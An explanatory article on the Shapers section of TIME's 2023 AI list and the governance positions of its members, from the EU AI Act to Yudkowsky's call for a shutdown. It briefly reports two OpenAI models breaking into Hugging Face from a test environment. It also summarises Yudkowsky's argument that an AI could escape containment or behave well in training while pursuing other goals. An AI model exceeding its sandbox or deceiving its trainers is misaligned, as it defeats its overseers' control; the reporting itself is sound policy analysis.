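# The Shapers section of TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI

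## Who was named in the Shapers section, and how were they chosen?

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people TIME magazine considers most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first edition on 7 September 2023 in four sections: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The Leaders were mostly company heads and investors, the Innovators mostly artists and founders, and the Thinkers mostly researchers. The Shapers section has 26 entries naming 27 people, among them government ministers, members of the US Congress, campaigners, a labour organiser, an artist and senior staff of three leading AI companies. Most of the 27 wanted a government, company or court to act on AI, but they disagreed widely about what it should do.

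### How TIME made the list

TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. They gathered hundreds of nominations, cut these down to the final group, and interviewed nearly everyone in it. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said TIME was looking for industry leaders, for people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and for innovators trying to use AI on social problems.

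TIME (2023) added in its press release that it had sought nominations from industry leaders as well as expert sources, so the AI industry helped propose names for a list that was partly about who should restrain it. The following year, TIME also consulted people from the 2023 list. The State of AI (2026), a blog, objected that when established people supply the recommendations, the result partly measures whom the field would like to see recognised rather than who is changing it. The objection seems fair, though TIME never presented the list as a measurement. Neither Jacobs's article nor the press release gives a scoring method, names the nominators or defines the four sections. The editors relied on their own judgement to choose the group, which Jacobs called "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI.

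Jacobs also disclosed that Marc and Lynne Benioff, who own TIME and co-chair it, had invested in AI start-ups, and that Salesforce, the business software company Marc Benioff runs, had invested in AI companies. Jacobs wrote that TIME had disclosed these investments where they were relevant, but the general notice doesn't name the companies that received them or give the amounts. Some links between the list and Salesforce are easy to find. Clara Shih, then chief executive of Salesforce AI, was among the Leaders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was a Shaper in 2023 and again in 2026, and TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026) ends with a note that Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic.

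The 2023 press release also announced events connected to the list, including talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, with the Shaper Alondra Nelson among the speakers. It also announced a dinner with Meta as "presenting partner" and another talk presented by Intel. None of this is evidence that an owner or a partner chose anyone on the list, and several of the Shapers were sharp critics of large technology companies.

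### The 26 entries

The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, reprinted the list with the post TIME gave for each person. The table lists the country where each person's institution is based, not the person's nationality.

| Name | Post printed by TIME in 2023 | Kind of institution | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alondra Nelson | Researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study and Policy Adviser | Research institute | US |
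| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the U.K.'s Frontier AI Taskforce | Government | UK |
| Audrey Tang | Minister of Digital Affairs, Taiwan | Government | Taiwan |
| Meredith Whittaker | President, Signal | Non-profit behind an encrypted messaging app | US |
| James Manyika | Senior Vice President, Research, Technology & Society, Google | AI company | US |
| Jack Clark | Co-Founder and Head of Policy, Anthropic | AI company | US |
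| Anna Makanju | Vice President of Global Affairs, OpenAI | AI company | US |
| Omar Al Olama | Minister of Artificial Intelligence, UAE | Government | UAE |
| Kelly McKernan | Artist | None | US |
| Eric Schmidt | Co-Founder, Schmidt Futures | Philanthropic funder | US |
| Margrethe Vestager | Executive Vice President, European Commission | EU executive | Belgium |
| Anna Eshoo | Representative, U.S. Congress | Legislature | US |
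| Richard Mathenge | Organizer, African Content Moderators Union | Trade union | Kenya |
| Sneha Revanur | Founder and President, Encode Justice | Youth campaign group | US |
| Tristan Harris | Co-Founder and Executive Director, Center for Humane Technology | Campaign group | US |
| Joy Buolamwini | Founder and Artist-in-Chief, Algorithmic Justice League | Campaign group | US |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-Founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research institute | US |
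| Verity Harding | Director of the AI & Geopolitics Project, Cambridge University | University | UK |
| Ted Lieu | Representative, U.S. Congress | Legislature | US |
| Sarah Chander | Senior Policy Advisor, European Digital Rights | Campaign group | Belgium |
| Nina Jankowicz | Vice President, Centre for Information Resilience | Research group on disinformation | UK |
| Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani | Co-Founders, Wadhwani AI | Philanthropic AI developer | India |
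| Elham Tabassi | Associate Director of Emerging Technologies, NIST | Government standards agency | US |
| Dan Hendrycks | Executive Director, Center for AI Safety | Research institute | US |
| Jess Whittlestone | Head of AI Policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Think tank | UK |
| John Honovich | Founder, IPVM | Trade publication on video surveillance | US |

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) names 100 people in 97 entries: 24 Leaders, 23 Innovators, 26 Shapers and 24 Thinkers. The Shapers were the largest of the four sections. Three entries are pairs: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, the Wadhwani brothers, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Daily Tribune's copy of the list has only 96 entries because it leaves out Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

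Seven of the 26 entries were for people with public posts: two national ministers, a European commissioner, two members of the US House of Representatives, the chair of a British government taskforce and an official at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Six people worked at universities, think tanks or research groups, four at campaign groups and three at AI companies. Two entries, Schmidt and the Wadhwanis, were for rich founders who paid for AI projects through philanthropy. The other four, McKernan, Mathenge, Whittaker and Honovich, fit none of these groups. These groupings are rough, since the research institutes of Hendrycks and Yudkowsky also tried to change public policy.

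Sixteen of the section's entries belonged to institutions in the United States and four to institutions in Britain. Two were in Brussels, and there was one each in Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and India. Latin America had none, and neither did China, although the Chinese government had brought rules for AI services like ChatGPT into force that August. TIME partly corrected China's absence in 2024, when it named the director of the country's internet regulator as a Leader and a Chinese law professor as a Shaper.

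The Shapers section included industry insiders as well as outsiders. Manyika, Clark and Makanju spoke for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in the same debates in which Vestager, Eshoo and Lieu were deciding what to require of those companies. TIME also listed some campaigners and policy researchers as Thinkers instead. These included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI; Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on a well-known study of bias in face-analysis software, was a Shaper. Absence from the section therefore means little, because TIME could easily have put someone with the same work and aims under another heading.

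### The setting in September 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Jacobs, by June 2023 it was already one of the fastest-growing new products in the history of technology. Jacobs later said that TIME launched the list in the wake of OpenAI's release (TIME, 2025). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their strongest systems for six months, and TIME published an essay by Yudkowsky that came up at a White House press briefing. In May hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and the US Congress had passed no general law on AI.

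*Generative AI*, as Jacobs defined it for TIME's readers, is AI that produces text, images, video or other content, with ChatGPT as the best-known case. A *foundation model* is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, so one model can support a chatbot, a translation service and a programming tool. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The last two terms overlap, and Hogarth's team in the British government went by both in 2023. It is the "AI Foundation Model Taskforce" in TIME's press release and the "Frontier AI Taskforce" in the list. Because a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may look ordinary three years later, a rule written for frontier AI needs a way to identify it.

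*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody had built it in 2023, and people disagreed about whether anyone might soon. *Extinction risk* is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, such as the wrongful identification of suspects, the exploitation of workers who label data, or faked sexual images of real people. Someone can worry about both extinction risk and present harms, but the Shapers tended to put one first, and this affected which remedies they asked for.

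Three of those remedies have names that are easy to confuse. *Voluntary commitments* are safety promises that aren't legally binding, so a company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. *Licensing* requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. *Red teaming* means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm, for example by coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. A company can promise red teaming voluntarily, or a government can require it as a condition of a licence.

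### The section in later editions

Eric Schmidt was the only 2023 Shaper TIME kept in the section in 2024. TIME again chose organisers of content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, but replaced Mathenge with Mophat Okinyi and Kauna Malgwi. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved from Leader to Shaper, and was a Leader again by 2026.

TIME published the fourth edition on 27 August 2026. Max Viltovsky's summary for the Russian site Lifehacker, *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (2026), listed Jack Clark, the US senator Bernie Sanders and the celebrity Paris Hilton among the Shapers. Clark had by then left the policy post and become Anthropic's head of public benefit. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) also put two Sequoia Capital investors, Pat Grady and Alfred Lin, under Shapers, whereas the investors on the 2023 list had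 been Leaders. *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, also named as Shapers Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN telecommunications agency, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor who campaigns for protections for creative workers.

The State of AI said it was new for critics on the list to have institutions behind them, citing Sanders and Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO. The scale was new, but the 2023 section had already included a union organiser and two members of Congress. The blog's complaint about the word "influential" is harder to answer, because a single list of 100 treats different kinds of influence as one. It compared Hilton, whose remarks on AI reach an enormous audience, with Liang Mong Song, a head of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, whose decisions limit what China can manufacture.

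Other critics looked at who was missing. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) objected that TIME had left out the heads of Nvidia and AMD, the two dominant makers of the graphics processors AI companies use to train their models, but had included Hilton, Sanders and the actor Ben Affleck. Huang had been on all three earlier lists. Nvidia's only entry was now its head of sustainability, Josh Parker, although several of Nvidia's rivals, suppliers and customers were represented. The part of the article reproduced in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su Snubbed By TIME's 2026 List* (2026) also objected to the absence of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Viltovsky took the omissions as a sign that attention had shifted from suppliers of computing power to the makers of applications.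 That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of the heads of Broadcom, Micron, Cerebras and CoreWeave, all of which sell chips or computing power.

*How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026), the letter that accompanied the list, is the closest TIME has come to a reply, though it predates the criticism. Jacobs wrote that the 100 represented the year's "key storylines" and the people who the editors thought had influenced them most. In the letter's subtitle, TIME promises "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". A preference for new names would explain why Huang and Hassabis were left out, but not why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the Amodeis and Clark, who had all been on the first list, were included again.

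## What did the officials, legislators and policy advisers want governments to do?

Nine of the Shapers approached AI mainly as a problem for governments. Margrethe Vestager wanted a binding law, and Ian Hogarth wanted a team inside government that could test the strongest models. Alondra Nelson wanted Congress to turn a set of rights into law, while Elham Tabassi had led work on a voluntary method for organisations to manage risk. The other five were two members of the US Congress, two ministers and a Cambridge researcher. The EU passed the law Vestager wanted, but in 2026 it postponed the part covering the harms she worried about most.

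### Vestager and the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when Vestager was its executive vice-president for digital policy. According to Digital SME, a European association of small technology firms, she went on leave on 5 September 2023, two days before TIME published its list. She was Denmark's candidate to run the European Investment Bank, and she returned to the Commission when another candidate won.

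The Act sorts AI by what people use it for, and the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The top level bans practices such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet to build facial-recognition databases. Sarah Chander, another Shaper, campaigned for wider bans. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must assess the risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The third level requires openness, so a chatbot's maker must tell users they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level and faces almost no new duties.

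Foundation models fit this scheme badly, because one model can have thousands of uses. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, but EU lawmakers added one during the negotiations, under the name "general-purpose AI models", with extra duties for the largest. If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for serious dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

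Vestager thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction. In a BBC interview in June 2023, she said she was more worried that AI would judge people by race, gender or address, for example when a bank decides on a mortgage or a town's social services decide on help, according to the Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*. In April 2024 she called these harms "individual existential risks", in Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024). She said that dealing with them first would leave governments better placed to deal with threats to humanity. Axios reported no reason for this, but one might be that regulators who have learnt to inspect a credit-scoring system will be better prepared for more serious threats.

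The EU has ended up doing it roughly the other way round. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament voted for a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, where the member states' governments vote, approved them on 29 June, and they came into force in late July. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the original deadlines.

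| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | In force; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
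| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The mortgages, job applications and university admissions that Vestager used as examples fall under the first of the postponed deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. It also states that it will not reduce the level of protection. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply, but a person rejected by a CV-sorting program in 2026 does not have the AI Act's safeguards.

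The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic. If she is right, the delay won't help anyone for long, because companies will face much the same duties in December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, cautions against describing the amendments as only a delay, because they also added bans.

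The EU's new ban on sexual images covers AI systems intended to produce them, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly do so if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, such as filtering or training the model to refuse. A general image generator with reasonable safeguards therefore stays legal, even if someone occasionally gets round them.

Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has only just started. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that has to do the evaluating has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). National governments were further behind. Gao Ya's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*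 (2026), notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was the previous August. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU learnt from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment.

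Shortly before she left the Commission at the end of November 2024, Vestager told MLex, a regulatory news service, that Europe should adopt AI without giving up its standards on safety and privacy. "I think we do have time to do it in a proper way," she said.

### Nelson's Blueprint and Tabassi's framework

The United States had no equivalent law in 2023, but it had two documents that told people what good practice would look like. Nelson had led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for much of 2022 and oversaw the first of them, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. TIME (2023) presented it as a response to generative AI. That is a little misleading, since the White House published it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and its main subject is automated decisions about people. Its five principles are easiest to follow with an example, such as a program that ranks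 job applicants:

- *Safe and effective systems*: someone tests the program before use and keeps checking it afterwards.
- *Algorithmic discrimination protections*: it doesn't mark people down because of race, sex, disability or similar traits.
- *Data privacy*: it collects only the data it needs, and applicants have a say in how the employer uses them.
- *Notice and explanation*: applicants know that a program is ranking them, and why it ranked them as it did.
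- *Human alternatives, consideration and fallback*: an applicant can ask for a person instead, or get a person to correct a mistake.

The 73-page Blueprint has no legal force, but Nelson hoped it would push Congress to legislate. She told TIME the matter was "incredibly urgent". She cited social media as a warning because she thought the country had responded to it too slowly.

Congress didn't act on the Blueprint, but for a while the executive branch did. President Biden cited it in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and in March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affects people's rights and to offer human review. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The budget office replaced its guidance that April, dropping much of the language about rights and equity but still telling agencies to test "high-impact"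 AI and to give people a way to appeal. So parts of Nelson's list remained in federal guidance after the Biden administration ended, but they only ever applied to the government's own use of AI, not to private employers.

Tabassi's document has a different purpose, which is to help organizations manage AI risk. Congress had told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for doing this, and Tabassi led the work. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that wanted to use the same ranking program might go through them like this.

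Under *govern*, the employer decides who is responsible for the program, how much risk to accept and who can switch it off. Under *map*, it works out what could go wrong and for whom. For instance, if the developer trained the program on the company's past hires and most were men, the program may have learnt to favour men. Under *measure*, the employer checks for such problems. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the program passes 300 men and 180 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and US enforcement agencies have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination. Under *manage*, the employer acts on the result and keeps measuring. It might retrain the program, have a person review the rejections or stop using the program.

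The framework leaves the employer to choose between these. In *Elham Tabassi*, TIME's interview with her for the 2023 list, Tabassi said that no system has zero risk and that each organisation needs to know its own "risk appetite". An employer willing to accept a lot of risk could go through all four functions, write everything down and carry on. Tabassi also acknowledged that it is hard to measure how widely people use a voluntary tool. The only company she could name as a user was Microsoft.

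NIST published a generative AI supplement to the framework in July 2024. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. An administration can rewrite such guidance without congressional approval.

### Hogarth and government testing

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies before he argued that the leading ones should slow down. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published his essay on "God-like" AI, by which he meant AI that people can neither understand nor control. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he asked companies to do more research on keeping AI under control, cooperate more and accept some government oversight. A column that Today in the Markets reposted adds that legislators should question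 the heads of AI laboratories under oath, and that governments should set up a joint research agency modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Two months later the British government gave Ian Hogarth a job with narrower aims. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it announced an initial £100 million for a team that would research AI safety while also "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of foundation models. The taskforce couldn't order companies to do anything, including slow down.

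Hogarth also changed his emphasis, telling TIME (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023) that the taskforce would put near-term risks first. He gave cyberattacks as an example, because companies were investing heavily in AI that writes code and the same tools would help people break into computers. The other priority was biosecurity, because AI might make it easier to design dangerous pathogens. He accepted that Britain couldn't compete in building models when a single training run might cost $100 million, but argued that safety research was far cheaper, so a government could still contribute to it.

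That depended on access to the models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access". When TIME asked two months later what access the government had, Hogarth declined to give details. He worked unpaid and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The government cited the sales as one example of the steps he had agreed to, but did not publish the full list.

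After an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. By late 2024 the institute was testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, together with its American counterpart. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

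The institute's 2026 results support Hogarth's worry about coding tools. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. Conditions favored the models because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The testers also ran the models with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the institute has some of the access that Hogarth wouldn't discuss in 2023. Sunak's promise, however, depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

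The American counterpart also began in November 2023, at NIST, and Tabassi became its chief technology officer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes later US policy as licensing in practice. It reports that a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its models at the government's request. In early November, The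 Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Eshoo, Lieu and Congress

The two legislators among the Shapers, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, were Democrats from California, and the bills they promoted in 2023 were modest. That June, they and the Republican Ken Buck introduced the National AI Commission Act, which would have created a commission of 20 experts, half of them chosen by each party, to recommend how the country should regulate AI. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, thought Congress didn't yet understand AI well enough to write detailed rules. He was willing to legislate at once on a narrow point, and backed a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control.

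Only a few companies could afford the computing power for advanced AI, so Eshoo's CREATE AI Act, introduced in July 2023, would have set up a national resource to give university researchers and others access to computers and data. Neither the commission nor the research resource would have required AI companies to do anything.

Both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Eshoo retired at the same time. House leaders had set up a bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, with Lieu as co-chair, and it did some of the work he had wanted a commission to do. The National Science Foundation had started a pilot of the research resource in January 2024, and other members reintroduced Eshoo's bill in 2025.

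The proposals of December 2026 go much further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, and neither is a separate bill to ban superintelligence.

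### Tang, Al Olama and Harding

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, wanted the public to help write the rules. Taiwan had been using Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. Nobody can reply, which discourages quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that win support in every group. In 2023 Tang's ministry began using such methods for AI, in what it called alignment assemblies. The clearest result came in 2024. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people joined an online discussion of faked advertisements and other false content. Tang left office in May, and a law passed that July made platforms check who was paying for advertisements. The law dealt with one use of AI and did not cover the training of models.

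Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, was more worried about missing out on AI. In 2023 he often compared it with the printing press. He said rulers in the Middle East had banned the press because they feared lost jobs and misinformation, and that the region lost centuries of progress as a result. But Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found little good evidence of a general ban, and Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the end of the fifteenth century. Al Olama advised governments to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself free, which is close to the original design of the EU's AI Act.

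In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, draws lessons from more recent cases, including in vitro fertilisation (IVF). After the first IVF birth in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose limits. The committee recommended that scientists should not keep embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Harding argues that a clear limit helped the public to accept the research. Her example is a good answer to Al Olama, although the law came twelve years after the first birth, and embryo research changed far more slowly than AI does.

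Al Olama and Nelson both joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI in October 2023, and a third Shaper, James Manyika of Google, co-chaired it. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. Neither can inspect or forbid anything, so they fall well short of Hogarth's joint laboratory and the nuclear inspectorate that Vestager cited as a precedent in her interview with Axios.

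### Binding law or voluntary rules?

Vestager told Axios that rights to fair and transparent decisions mean nothing without rules to enforce them. She also denied that regulation holds technology back: "We regulate technology because we want people and business to embrace it." In *Understanding Europe's approach to AI*, she wrote that the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers would help protect users until legal duties began.

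Tabassi objected to detailed rules that treat every use alike. She told TIME that such rules would fit few cases and could stifle innovation. As an example, she contrasted unlocking a phone with your face and the police using facial recognition. This is a sound argument for sorting AI by risk, but it doesn't show that the rules should be voluntary, since the EU's AI Act draws the same distinction and is binding. Tabassi didn't oppose legislation, and favoured some common rules with others made for particular uses.

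She argued more persuasively that a law can't be clear or enforceable until someone has worked out what terms like "AI safety" mean technically. The EU had this problem in 2026, when it had the law but not the standards companies needed to follow it.

Events in the United States make the voluntary approach look worse, however. An employer can ignore NIST's framework without penalty, and a new president could drop Nelson's principles within a day. When the US government decided to hold back particular models in June 2026, it had no AI law to use, so it turned to export controls. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks under a system whose terms the government won't publish. A licensing law like the one Schiff proposes might be stricter, but Congress would have to write the conditions down.

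## What did those who feared catastrophe, and those from AI companies and foundations, want?

A licensing law like Schiff's makes sense only if some developers can meet its conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nobody could yet build superintelligence safely, and he wanted governments to stop the work altogether. Dan Hendrycks, Jess Whittlestone and Tristan Harris also feared catastrophe but wanted less drastic measures. The Shapers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wanted governments to set some rules while their companies kept building, and critics suspected that the rules would mainly suit the companies. Eric Schmidt and the Wadhwani brothers funded efforts to speed up AI adoption.

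### Yudkowsky and the call for a shutdown

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. By 2022 he had given up hope of solving the problem in time, so he began trying to persuade people not to build the systems. On 29 March 2023 TIME published his essay *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, explaining why he hadn't signed the letter calling for a six-month pause.

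He thought the danger would begin when AI became smarter than people. Researchers can't calculate where that point lies, so a laboratory might pass it without noticing. They also don't know how to make an AI care about people, because a modern model is a huge array of numbers that nobody can read. An AI that didn't care would have no reason to spare people if it had another use for what they are made of. People would lose a conflict with it as surely as a ten-year-old would lose to a strong chess program. Keeping the AI inside a computer wouldn't help for long, since it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.

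Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argued that a failure to make superintelligence safe would kill everyone, so the first attempt has to work. He also expected the research to be slow. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from first proposal to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long, or about 30 years, while the letter asked for a pause of six months.

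He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies. Governments would close the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would have to keep lowering the cap, because better methods could let people train a dangerous model with less computing power. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

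Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered within two days. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had stated the consequences of his proposal openly so that people could argue about whether to accept them. He opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. The risk he meant was that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre. He admitted that attacking a country that had signed nothing would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

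Whether the plan is worth its dangers depends on how likely extinction is. TIME reported in 2023 that he put the chance at 99%. At that level, even a serious risk of nuclear war looks like the better choice, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. To someone who puts the chance at 1%, enforcing the ban could easily seem more dangerous than the AI.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training an AI with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, but humans ended up wanting things that had only gone along with reproduction, and invented birth control and artificial sweeteners. They argue that training can likewise produce an AI that behaves well in training but wants something else. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers have far more control than evolution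 did, since they can test and correct a model along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such tests only cover AIs too weak to defeat humanity, not the later one that could. The book also proposes that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought part of this programme to Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The United States would seek the same ban abroad through agreements and measures such as export controls.

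The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem because it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the usual meaning. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that the bill would make today's AI illegal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. But its supporters include employees of the leading laboratories. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", which is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2023.

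### Hendrycks, the extinction statement and deterrence

Yudkowsky asked for so much that few people with power could agree with him in public. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, asked for much less. On 30 May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

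The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. By September, more than 500 academics and industry leaders had signed, as had Ted Lieu, but no leader of Meta had. The statement was so short that it committed signatories to nothing, so someone who wanted a worldwide ban could sign it alongside the head of a company training its next model. It made extinction risk a respectable subject for governments, though opponents said it drew attention away from present harms.

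Hendrycks told TIME, "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor." A company that slows down to test its model may lose to one that doesn't, so even cautious companies cut corners. His centre had warned in its newsletter that a new AI company under Elon Musk would make this worse. Musk founded the company, xAI, in July 2023, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser.

Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, and argued that with Musk's money xAI would be a leading company whether he helped or not. This removed the financial conflict but left another, because the head of a charity that warned about the AI race was now lending his reputation to a company in it. That conflict became clear in July 2025, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Hendrycks said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't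 check the results.

He expected the worst competition to be between armies. If countries fell into an international arms race over AI, he told TIME, there would be an 80% chance of a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. That figure applies only if an arms race happens, so a 50% chance of a race would add 40 percentage points to the overall risk, and a 10% chance would add eight. TIME's profile includes no estimate of how likely an arms race is.

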